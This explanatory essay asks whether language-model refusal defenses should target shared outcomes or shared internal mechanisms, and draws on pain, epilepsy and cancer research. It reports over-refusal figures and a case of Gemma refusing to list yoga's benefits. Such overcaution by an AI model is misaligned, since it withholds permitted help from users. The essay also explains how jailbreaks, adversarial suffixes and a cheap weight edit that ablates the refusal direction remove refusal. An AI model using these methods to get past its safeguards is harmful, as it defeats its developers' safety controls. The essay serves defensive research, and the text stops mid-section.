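# Should refusal defenses target shared outcomes or the many mechanisms that reach them?

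## Refusal, jailbreaks and degeneracy

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most public versions answer questions and follow instructions. Refusal means declining a request. Engineers teach the model which requests to refuse during safety training, a late stage of development. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model's internal parameters, that leads to unsafe compliance, in which the model gives the kind of harmful help it was trained to withhold.

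Jailbreaks alter different things inside a model, but they all get it to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Biologists use the term degeneracy for different structures producing the same result, and they have studied why treatments aimed at one cause fail in such cases. Refusal defenses that protect only one part of a model may fail for the same reason.

### How a model learns to refuse

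A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model contains a great deal of information, some of it dangerous, and the developer has not yet trained it to refuse any requests.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer shows the model requests together with the answers it ought to give, and some of these pairs match a harmful request with a refusal. A few such pairs go a long way. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which takes the figures from Bianchi and colleagues (2023), a share of about 5% is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The weight that each kind of example carries also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, in essence, as

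loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

where a loss measures how improbable the model makes the desired answer, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may cost some ordinary helpfulness.

Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. *RISA* (2026) credits InstructGPT, an OpenAI system, with combining the two stages, and describes a later shortcut that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Some newer methods add reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, for example, has the model work through a written safety policy before it answers. Developers also attack their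 own models and train them to refuse the prompts that worked, which is called adversarial training.

None of these steps is meant to delete what the base model learned. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) treats refusal training as a way to resist misuse in models that still have potentially dangerous knowledge. A jailbreak can bypass refusal and reach the underlying ability because that ability remains in the model.

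Researchers track the result with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, under a given attack, that the model answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured both before and after training. They took small base models and trained each in three ways: by plain supervised fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on examples that reason about safety before answering, and by preference optimization, which learns from better and worse answers. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a test set that the team used both plainly and under six kinds of attack. The harmless ones came from XSTest, whose prompts tend to look dangerous without being so. These are the percentages for two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

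| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 | 6.0 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 | 59.6 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Preference optimization | 1.2 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

Fewer attacks succeeded against each of the six trained models, but five of the six also refused far more harmless requests than before. The exception was Gemma after fine-tuning with reasoning, which suggests that better resistance to attacks doesn't have to come with such a large increase in refusals of harmless requests.

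An attack success rate also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The Llama model that answered 1.2% of the StrongREJECT requests answered 21.8% of those in WildJailbreak, a different collection of adversarial prompts. Nguyen's team used another language model to judge which answers were harmful, so the judge's mistakes also affect the figure. The number of attempts matters too. From developers' own reports on major models, Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time.

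### Attacks through the prompt and changes to the weights

A prompt attack changes what the model reads without changing the model itself, so anyone who can send text to the model can try one. Some attacks wrap the request in a role or a story, some disguise its wording with a code, and some add text optimised by a computer search to get past refusal.

The other kind of jailbreak alters the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's interface, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains, whereas an open-weight model is a file that people can download, run and adapt, and that no one can recall. Anyone with the file can train the model further on harmful examples or edit the weights directly. Some developers of closed models also sell customers limited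 further training, which gives those customers a more restricted way to make the same kind of change.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, call such changes tampering, a term that also covers direct interference with a model's internal representations as it runs. They tried nine forms of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which excluded attacks that left the model too damaged to be useful. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack. Tampering can also be accidental, because further training on harmless data can weaken refusal.

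A prompt attack has to work again on every request, while a change to the weights affects all later requests and is present in every copy of the file. Those copies also reach people who can remove whatever the developer built around the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who run a model themselves can trivially disable filters on its input and output.

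### Activations and the refusal direction

Both kinds of jailbreak take effect through activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for a particular input. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

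x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Because every component reads from the same total and adds to it, a researcher can inspect the stream between two layers, or change it there and see how the model's output changes.

A vector of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a vector of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space. To look for one connected with refusal, they run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract the averages:

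r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is the difference-in-means formula. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 requests of each sort to compute it. The subtraction by itself shows only that the two sets of activations differ. To find out whether the difference matters to refusal, the researcher has to intervene. Ablation means removing a component or a direction to see what depended on it, and for a direction the operation is a projection:

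h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

Here h is an activation, r̂ is r divided by its length, and h·r̂ is the dot product, which gives how much of h lies along r̂.

In a toy model with two-number activations, two harmful requests produce (5, 5) and (7, 3), with mean (6, 4), and two harmless requests produce (2, 1) and (4, −1), with mean (3, 0). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful activation (5, 5) has 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 units along r̂, while the harmless (2, 1) has only 2. Ablating the direction turns (5, 5) into (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and it turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) as well. Later layers would receive identical numbers for a harmful and a harmless request and could not treat them differently. Adding r to the harmless activation gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), which is identical to the harmful one. Real activations never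 line up this neatly, and ablation in a real model leaves thousands of other dimensions untouched.

A refusal direction is one that lowers refusal when ablated and raises it when added. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 open chat models. They also showed that a permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction while the model runs, so the method can also be used as a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and they cite evidence that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

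A mechanism is an internal computation that causally affects whether the model refuses, and a refusal direction is part of one. A route is the chain of internal changes by which one jailbreak leads to unsafe compliance. Several routes may share a mechanism. For example, a role-play prompt and an encoded prompt could both work by suppressing the same refusal direction.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

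In a 2001 review, the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Redundancy means having identical parts that do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares a boat with sails and oars, whose propulsion is degenerate, to one with twin engines, whose propulsion is redundant.

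The genetic code is a standard example of degeneracy. DNA has four bases (A, C, G and T), and cells read them in groups of three, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets. But *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* notes that only twenty amino acids make up the proteins of the human body. Many triplets therefore specify the same amino acid as another triplet. TTA and CTT both specify leucine, so a mutation that swaps one for the other doesn't change the protein's sequence.

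However, degenerate parts by definition function similarly in some conditions and differently in others, while redundant parts are always interchangeable (Whitacre, 2010, *Degeneracy*). For example, changing the middle T to a C in the two leucine triplets turns TTA into a triplet for serine and CTT into one for proline. The same change to two copies of TTA would make both code for serine.

Machine-learning researchers often use these words more loosely. Nguyen and colleagues call refusal "redundant" in two of their Gemma models because many components contribute to it about equally, although the components are not identical.

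Degeneracy in language models can help either attackers or defenders. When structurally different routes lead to unsafe compliance, an attacker who finds one closed can try another. Defenders benefit when several structurally different mechanisms produce refusal, because an attack that disables one may leave the others in place.

### Where a defense can act

A defense can act at five levels between a request and any resulting harm: the input, an internal mechanism, the output text, the information a user gains, and harm in the world.

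An input filter can block a suspicious prompt before the model sees it. Conventional refusal training also relies on the prompt, teaching the model to comply or refuse based on the intent the wording reveals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this training with OpenAI's o3, which refused one wording of a technical question about pyrotechnics but fully answered another that asked for the same information.

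A mechanism-level defense protects or repairs a particular internal mechanism, for example by training the model to keep refusing when someone disturbs its refusal direction. Monitors that read activations as the model runs also work inside the model, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current ones are not robust or reliable.

The remaining levels are outcome-level defenses, which respond to what the model produces or the harm it enables, regardless of how the model got there. An output filter checks the answer before the user receives it. Yuan and colleagues apply the same test during training by lowering the reward when the answer itself violates the safety policy.

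Output text and information gained can come apart, because a person may learn something dangerous from several answers that are each acceptable. The attack success rate misses this, as Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue, because it counts forbidden outputs. They measure instead how far the exchange raises an adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question, from p(before) to p(after):

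leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores about 0.02, because the adversary still has almost no idea of the answer.

The last level is harm in the world, where defenses need no access to the model. A bank can stop a fraudulent transfer whether or not a language model wrote the message that prompted it. Bengio and colleagues call this layer societal resilience, the ability of social systems to resist, recover from or adapt to harms.

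Developers already combine safeguards at several levels, a strategy called defense in depth. When many routes lead to unsafe compliance, it is an open question whether refusal defenses should target the outcome those routes share or the mechanisms behind them. One position is to find the mechanism that most attacks have in common and protect it. Another is to build several independent refusal mechanisms, so that no single attack disables them all. The outcome-level position is to act on what the model produces, or on the harm it enables, whatever happened inside the model. Advocates of these positions disagree about how many routes there are, whether harmful outcomes are easier to recognise than routes, and whether any defense can be complete, meaning that it blocks every route to the outcome for a stated set of attackers.

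## What pain and epilepsy research found about single-target treatment

Neuropathic pain comes from damage to the nervous system and is hard to treat. Only about 30% of patients get even moderate relief from the available treatments, according to *Similar excitability through different sodium channels and implications for the analgesic efficacy* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Some researchers blame the animal studies or the design of the trials. *Criticality and degeneracy in injury-induced changes in primary afferent excitability* (Ratté, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) offered a biological explanation. Several molecular faults can each make a nerve cell overactive, so a drug that corrects one may leave the patient in pain because of another.

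A refusal defense that blocks only one route could fail in the same way, but the biological evidence is mixed. Some single-target treatments work, and the experiments give some idea of when.

### Several ways across one tipping point

A neuron signals by firing spikes, which are brief jumps in the voltage across its membrane. Ions flowing through channels in the membrane produce them. Ratté and colleagues modelled the current through a set of channels as

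I = g × m × (V − E)

where g is the conductance when every channel is open, m is the fraction open at that moment, V is the voltage, and E is the voltage at which the current would change direction. E is +50 millivolts for sodium and −100 for potassium. These neurons start to spike at about −35 millivolts, where V − E is −85 for sodium and +65 for potassium. The opposite signs mean that sodium current flows into the cell and raises its voltage, while potassium current flows out and lowers it.

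The team studied sensory neurons that mostly carry harmless touch but can cause pain after an injury. When a steady stimulus begins, a healthy neuron fires once and goes quiet as its voltage settles back to a stable resting state. If the inward current becomes strong enough relative to the outward current, a sufficiently strong stimulus makes the resting state unstable, a change called a Hopf bifurcation, and the neuron fires repeatedly. The model neuron behaved normally with a sodium conductance of 2.0 and a potassium conductance of 2.5, but fired repeatedly with the two values swapped.

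The tipping point is the boundary between these two kinds of behaviour. Changes in conductance may have little visible effect until they move the neuron across it. Lowering potassium conductance can do this, as can raising sodium conductance or doing a little of both.

To test the prediction, the researchers took neurons from uninjured rats and changed one conductance at a time. They blocked potassium channels with drugs and added sodium conductance with a dynamic clamp, in which a computer reads the neuron's voltage and injects the current that extra channels would have carried. The table shows how many neurons began to fire repeatedly.

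| Change | Neurons from skin | Neurons from muscle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 23 | 0 of 27 |
| Potassium channels blocked | 8 of 15 | 1 of 12 |
| Virtual sodium conductance added | 9 of 19 | 16 of 20 |

Two quite different changes therefore produced the same abnormal firing in skin neurons. Muscle neurons had less than half as much of the relevant potassium current, so the drugs had little to block. This explains the result for muscle neurons, even though they were closer to the tipping point and typically needed about 40% less added sodium conductance to cross it. A change that readily produces abnormal firing in one kind of cell may have little effect in another, even when both cells can reach the same state.

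Small changes also added up. Neither change alone made eight of the neurons fire repeatedly, but both together did in seven of them. Opposing changes cancelled out, with extra potassium conductance stopping the repeated firing that extra sodium conductance had caused in all three neurons tested.

The team then studied rats with injured nerves, in which 11 of 20 neurons from muscle and 1 of 9 from skin had crossed the tipping point. Adding virtual potassium conductance restored normal firing in all 10 overactive neurons they tested, and riluzole, a drug that reduces sodium current, did so in all 4. The neurons needed only a small change, which suggests that they were just past the tipping point.

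These reversals are a problem for the simplest argument against single-target drugs. An injury alters many channels at once, yet a single change was enough to return each neuron to normal. If many different changes can produce the abnormal state, many can also reverse it, and a drug needs to make only one of them, so degeneracy alone can't explain why long-term treatment so often fails.

Neurons adjust their channels to keep their excitability near a set point. Ratté and colleagues suggested that if an injury moves the set point, a neuron might respond to a drug by changing its other channels until it was overactive again. They therefore proposed that doctors treat all the misregulated conductances together or reset the faulty regulation. They didn't test this proposal. In their experiments, they made changes abruptly so that the neurons would have no time to compensate, and they gave no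 animal a long course of treatment.

Compensation is also plausible because mice whose pain-sensing neurons lack two important sodium channels, NaV1.7 and NaV1.8, still develop neuropathic pain. Goaillard and Dufour (2014), in *The pros and cons of degeneracy*, suggested that potassium conductance might fall in these mice to match the missing sodium conductance. They also gave a reason to treat two targets even if neurons don't compensate. If excitability were simply sodium conductance minus potassium conductance, lowering sodium conductance by one unit and raising potassium conductance by one unit would move the neuron twice as far from the tipping point as either change alone, so it would take a larger disturbance to push the neuron back.

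### When the important channel changes

No drug specific to NaV1.7 has passed clinical trials, according to Xie (2025) in *Nav1.8 and Chronic Pain*. NaV1.7 had looked like an ideal target for pain drugs because people born without a working version of it feel no pain, and drugs that block it worked well in animals.

Xie and colleagues found a possible reason by accident while working with mouse nociceptors, the neurons that respond to harmful stimuli such as intense heat. They used tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks NaV1.7 and several other sodium channels but not NaV1.8. The poison did not change the firing pattern of neurons taken from the animal a few hours earlier. In neurons kept in a dish for four to seven days, it stopped repeated firing in all but one. Before the poison, the fresh and older neurons needed about the same current to fire, and their spikes were about the same height.

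More selective drugs showed which channels were responsible. A NaV1.8 blocker stopped repeated firing in 7 of 8 fresh neurons. It had almost no effect on the older neurons, which now relied on both NaV1.7 and NaV1.3. The neurons' excitability had stayed much the same, although the channels producing it had changed.

The team then tested whether one channel could replace another. In fresh neurons, they blocked NaV1.8, which ended the repeated firing, then used a dynamic clamp to add a virtual NaV1.7 current. Repeated firing returned in 3 of 3 neurons. In older neurons, they blocked NaV1.7 and added virtual NaV1.8, which restored it in 4 of 4. The samples were small, and the team had to tune the strength of the added current for each cell. But this tests substitution more directly than inferring it from the presence of both channels.

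The channels still differ in that NaV1.7 opens at lower voltages than NaV1.8 and shuts off more readily. The team's simulations suggest that NaV1.7 starts the first spike in a rested neuron and NaV1.8 starts all the later ones. Laboratories could therefore disagree about which channel matters if one recorded only single spikes and another recorded a series.

A similar shift happens in living animals. The researchers injected an inflammatory substance into the hind paws of mice and examined their neurons three days later. A NaV1.7 blocker stopped repeated firing in 5 of 12 neurons from these mice and in none of 9 from untreated mice. The drug also made the inflamed mice less sensitive to heat and touch but had no measurable effect on healthy mice. So a selective drug can work in a degenerate system when the cells depend on its target.

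It may be hard to know whether they do. Neurons from the inflamed mice varied widely, and in 4 of the 12 the NaV1.7 blocker promoted repeated firing. Gene activity was also a poor guide. As neurons aged in the dish, they produced less messenger RNA for NaV1.7, even though they relied on the channel more. Only measurements of the protein and of the current matched the change in behaviour.

NaV1.7 drugs may also have failed for reasons other than degeneracy. Some researchers think the drugs didn't block enough of the channels in patients. People born without NaV1.7 have increased signalling by the body's own opioids, and naloxone, which blocks opioids, can restore their sense of pain. Their painlessness may therefore come partly from an effect that a NaV1.7 blocker doesn't reproduce.

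### A single-target drug that works

Suzetrigine is the clearest evidence that a drug with one target can succeed. It blocks the sodium channel NaV1.8 and is more than 31,000 times as selective for it as for any other, according to *From ion channel biology to clinical practice* (Bravo, Ajala and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 the US FDA approved it for moderate to severe acute pain in adults, as the first of a new class of medicines.

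The approval rested on two trials in which patients took suzetrigine, a placebo or an opioid combination after surgery on the abdomen or the foot. All could also take ibuprofen if they needed it. Suzetrigine reduced pain significantly more than the placebo in both trials. *Genetic and Molecular Regulation of Neuronal Excitability in Anesthesia and Pain* (2026) reports advantages of 48.4 and 29.3 on a measure that adds up pain relief over 48 hours, or an average of about 1 and 0.6 points on a ten-point pain scale.

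The benefit is therefore real but modest. *Beyond Opioids* (2025) reports that in an earlier pair of trials, only the highest dose did significantly better than the placebo. The later trials didn't show that suzetrigine was better than the opioid combination of hydrocodone and acetaminophen. Human neurons can also keep firing to some extent when suzetrigine blocks NaV1.8, as you would expect if other channels can partly do its job. But nobody has shown that this remaining firing limits pain relief in patients.

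Suzetrigine's success doesn't settle the dispute about neuropathic pain. The trials lasted two days and tested the drug on pain from fresh surgical wounds, so neurons had little time to change which channels they relied on. Xie and colleagues had also found that healthy mouse nociceptors depend mainly on NaV1.8, the channel suzetrigine blocks. This success therefore fits their conclusion that a selective drug works when its target is dominant. Long-term nerve pain is a harder test. Trials in diabetic nerve pain and in pain from compressed spinal nerves were still under way when Bravo and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

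Bravo and colleagues also make a good argument for narrow targeting. Local anaesthetics block many sodium channels and stop pain very effectively, but a whole-body dose would be toxic, so doctors mostly use them in one place at a time. A drug that affects only NaV1.8 is somewhat weaker but safer. Patients can take one such drug, suzetrigine, as a tablet, and its most common side effects in the trials were itching, muscle spasms, a rash and a raised level of one enzyme in the blood.

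### Measuring how degenerate a system is

NaV1.7 could replace NaV1.8 directly, but compensation can also pass through a chain of parts. Suppose one worker in a shop can run the till or stack shelves, and another can stack shelves or make deliveries. When deliveries pile up and the till is quiet, the first worker can take over the shelves so that the second can make deliveries. Spare capacity at the till then helps with deliveries, even though neither worker can do both jobs. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, simulated systems of proteins that overlapped in this way and compared them with systems built from interchangeable copies. The overlapping systems coped better with changes in their environment, especially large ones. Counting only the direct substitutes for a part can therefore underestimate how well a system will work without it.

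Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a way to put a number on degeneracy in 1999. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, restate it. The measure starts from entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which gives the uncertainty about a system's state in bits. The mutual information between a group of elements X and the system's output O is

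MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

and gives the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. Mutual information has no direction, so it can't by itself show that the elements affect the output. To find that out, the researcher feeds random noise into the elements and measures how much information about them reaches the output. A superscript P, for perturbation, marks this version. For a system of n elements, degeneracy is then

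D(X; O) = Σ (k = 1 to n) [ ⟨MIᴾ(Xₖ; O)⟩ − (k/n) × MIᴾ(X; O) ]

Here Xₖ is a group of k elements, and the angle brackets mean an average over all groups of that size. The last term is the share of influence a group would have if influence grew in proportion to size, so that half the elements had half the influence. Degeneracy is high when small groups affect the output by much more than this share.

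In a simple example, two switches can each turn on the same lamp. If one switch stays off and the other flips at random, the lamp shows the second switch's exact position, which is 1 bit of information. If both flip at random, the lamp is on three quarters of the time and carries 0.81 bits about the pair. The sum is (1 − 0.81/2) + (0.81 − 0.81), or about 0.59. If each switch has its own lamp, one switch gives 1 bit and the pair gives 2, so the sum is (1 − 1) + (2 − 2) = 0.

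Replacing one of the switches with a motion sensor that had the same effect on the lamp would leave the score at 0.59, because the formula doesn't include what the parts are made of. A researcher who wants to show degeneracy rather than plain duplication has to show separately that the parts differ.

Kocaoglu and Alexander found other difficulties when they applied the measure to simulated gene networks of ten on-off elements. Cutting connections appeared to increase degeneracy, because an isolated element never changes and the measure can't distinguish it from a robust one. Making every element occasionally flip at random fixed this problem. Some individual networks also scored below zero, and the biological meaning of a negative score is unclear.

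System size is the most serious obstacle. A system of 100 on-off elements has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and estimating the entropy accurately would require a simulation long enough to visit them all. Kocaoglu and Alexander concluded that the calculation is infeasible even for moderately sized networks. It is even less feasible for a language model, whose activations contain thousands of numbers at every layer. The formula is still useful for defining degeneracy, but we can't use it to count the routes to unsafe compliance.

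### Treating the state and not the cause

A doctor doesn't always need to know which route led to a disease. In epilepsy, groups of neurons become so excitable that they produce seizures, and this can happen in many ways. *Degeneracy in epilepsy* (Stöber, Batulin and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of more than 200 ion channel genes, which found that healthy people, like patients, often carry several mutations in genes known to raise the risk. Some combinations make seizures more likely, while in others the mutations' effects cancel out.

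Stöber and colleagues argue that treatment can reverse hyperexcitability without undoing its cause. Many anticonvulsant drugs strengthen inhibition, the signals neurons use to reduce one another's activity, and in many cases this stops neurons from firing together regardless of why they started. The same reasoning applies to the rat experiments, where extra potassium conductance returned every overactive neuron to normal even though the injury had changed much else.

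There are important exceptions. Benzodiazepines strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that normally inhibits neurons. In some patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, neurons no longer control their chloride levels properly, and GABA excites them instead. A benzodiazepine might make these patients' seizures worse.

Drugs that block sodium channels raise a similar problem. In Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy, many patients have a mutation that weakens sodium channels in inhibitory neurons. These neurons already fire too little. Blocking more of their channels may do nothing or cause further harm, so doctors usually avoid these drugs. Patients whose mutation makes a different sodium channel overactive usually benefit greatly from the same drugs. Both groups have seizures, so doctors need to know the cause to choose the right treatment.

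The cause matters in these cases because the treatment acts through parts of the nervous system that the disease may have altered. Increasing inhibition works as a general treatment only if inhibition still suppresses neural activity. A defense for a language model could have the same weakness if it relied on a part of the model that some jailbreaks disable.

### Networks with a narrow core

A treatment can work regardless of the cause only if the routes from the different causes meet somewhere. Many biological networks have such a meeting point. Biologists call these networks bow ties because many inputs narrow to a small core, which then leads to many outputs. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares them to the railway yard at Bologna, where wagons arrive from many places, pass along a few closely supervised tracks and leave for many destinations.

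Metabolism has a narrow core. The body breaks down many different nutrients into a few energy carriers and 12 simple molecules, then uses these to make about 70 larger building blocks, from which it assembles everything else. The immune system's core is even narrower. More than a thousand kinds of microbial molecule can act on about ten receptors, whose signals pass through only four adaptor molecules and switch on more than 500 genes.

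A narrow core makes a network easier to control but also gives an attacker an obvious target. Anything that takes over the core can disable the whole system or make it cause harm. Mice that lack certain core immune proteins can't detect infections properly and die. The core of metabolism is densely connected and can survive the failure of a single component, but signalling networks are more fragile because they tend to rely on a handful of molecules.

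The same would apply to refusal. If most jailbreaks work by changing the same small part of a model, both defenders and attackers can focus on that part.

### Several protections at once

The brain also protects itself in several ways at once. The dentate gyrus, a region that helps keep seizures from spreading through the hippocampus, contains cells that are naturally hard to excite and receive unusually strong inhibition. Most inhibition acts at synapses, the junctions between neurons, but some acts elsewhere on the cell. Stöber and colleagues report that in some animal models of epilepsy, this second kind persists or even increases when inhibition at the synapses weakens. Several kinds of injury can still make this protection fail.

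Cancer researchers have worked out more exactly when adding a second treatment helps. A targeted drug may shrink a tumor dramatically, but the cancer can return from a few resistant cells. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic and colleagues (2013) built a mathematical model of this process using data from melanoma patients and applied it to other patients with advanced cancers. They found that two drugs given together would control the disease in most patients for a long time, provided no single mutation made a cell resistant to both. Patients with more extensive cancer would need three.

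Some invented numbers show why that condition matters so much. Suppose that a tumor has a billion cells, that one cell in ten million resists drug A, and that one in ten million resists drug B. Either drug alone would leave about 100 survivors. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, the expected number of cells that resist both is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵

so about one such tumor in 100,000 would contain a survivor. Now add a mutation that resists both drugs and occurs in only one cell in a hundred million. It is ten times rarer than resistance to either drug, yet it leaves about 10 survivors in every tumor, a million times as many as before.

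Bozic and colleagues found that giving two drugs together was much more effective than giving one after the other. In the example, drug A alone would leave 100 cells, which could grow back into a tumor of a billion cells that all resist A. By the time the doctor tried drug B, about 100 of these cells would resist it as well. Repairing a model after each successful jailbreak is like giving the drugs in sequence, because an attacker can deal with each repair separately.

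### What an analogy to refusal requires

The medical evidence applies to refusal only if the two problems share certain features. One is a common state that a defense can act on. The overactive neurons had all crossed the same kind of tipping point, and the researchers could recognise this from the firing and reverse it. A language model would need something comparable, such as an internal change that most successful jailbreaks produce. The refusal direction is a candidate. If jailbreaks have nothing in common inside the model, a defense couldn't act on all of them before the output, and the comparison with neurons would be much less useful.

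Something must also find the remaining routes after a defense closes one. In neurons, regulation does this by adjusting the channels automatically. In tumors, cells mutate and the resistant ones survive. A language model has no such process of its own. Its weights stay fixed while it answers, so a route that a developer has closed stays closed until someone changes the model. Instead, people search for the other routes. Jailbreakers do this deliberately, can learn from each refusal and can share what works.

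An attacker may find a route that no automatic process would reach, including one that defeats several protections at once. But attackers can give up, run out of money or lose access to the model, whereas a neuron's regulation never stops. The proposal to reset faulty regulation has no close equivalent inside the model. The nearest would be to make an attacker's search harder, for example by closing the accounts of people who keep probing, but that is impossible once they have their own copy of the weights.

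Finally, the side effects have to be tolerable. Stöber and colleagues favour treating several targets but accept that this makes side effects more likely, and local anaesthetics show that a very effective treatment can be too dangerous for general use. The equivalent side effect for a language model is over-refusal. A model that declined every request would block every route to unsafe compliance but would be useless. A broader defense is worth having only if it prevents more harm than a narrow one and refuses no more harmless requests than users and developers will accept.

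## The case for protecting the mechanism that most attacks share

People can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, so a developer who trains a model against each disguise separately will always be behind. Protecting a shared mechanism would avoid this. If role-play, coded wording and computer-optimised text all have to make the same change inside a model before it complies, blocking that change would also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

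Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues state this position most strongly in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). They describe a "universal mechanism" by which jailbreaks remove a model's refusal direction, so the model processes a harmful request as if it were harmless. This justifies a defense only if refusal depends mainly on that direction and different jailbreaks work by weakening it.

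### One direction in thirteen models

The idea comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated a candidate direction at every layer and at each token position between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. They tested the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on anything else.

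They then tested the chosen direction on 100 new harmful requests, nearly all of which the models normally refused. When they ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models gave harmful answers. Adding it at a single layer was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

On some models, the permanent edit to the weights worked as well as attacks optimised by computer search for each request. Qwen 14B complied with 84.3% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, after the edit and 83.5% under the best of those attacks. The edit cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and left most other abilities nearly intact. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 79.9 to 79.8. So if refusal has a narrow core,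 anyone with the weights can attack it cheaply.

Llama 2 was an exception. Its developer supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each request, which includes explicit safety guidelines. The edited 70B version complied with 62.9% of harmful requests without the prompt, but only 4.4% with it. The edit prevents a model from representing the refusal direction at all, so something else in Llama 2 was probably still producing refusals.

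To find out whether prompt attacks affect the same direction, the team studied an adversarial suffix, which is apparently meaningless text that gets past refusal when added to a request. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. Activity along the refusal direction stayed high with the random text but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the suffix.

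The researchers also found a likely reason. Each layer's attention component consists of many heads, which work in parallel and draw on different parts of the text. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the request itself, where the harmful content was. The suffix shifted their attention from the request to itself. Arditi's team offered this only as an explanation of how one suffix worked on one small model.

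### What different jailbreaks have in common

Yu and colleagues extended the comparison to three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and four kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, prompts rewritten by a second language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and handwritten templates. For successful attacks, they measured the average change in the model's activations. In all but the earliest layers, this change pointed away from the refusal direction much more consistently than chance would predict.

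They then reran the successful attacks while resetting the activity along the refusal direction to its average level for harmful requests without an attack. Success rates dropped sharply for all four kinds of attack, and the quality of the models' writing didn't suffer. This is better evidence than the similarity of the changes, because it shows that the attacks work far less often when activity along the refusal direction stays at its usual level.

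Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, started from the attacks instead of from refusal. They assembled 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and tested seven models from the Vicuna, Qwen, MPT and Llama families. For each type that worked on a model, they calculated a jailbreak vector:

v = mean(requests with the jailbreak) − mean(the same requests without it)

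If two types of jailbreak change the model in the same way, subtracting the vector for one should also stop the other. To test this, the team collected jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the starting success rate was 100%, and subtracted each type's vector in turn at a middle layer. The types varied widely. Some asked the model to play an unscrupulous character, some asked for a poem or an encyclopedia article, some buried the request among distracting tasks, and one added optimised nonsense.

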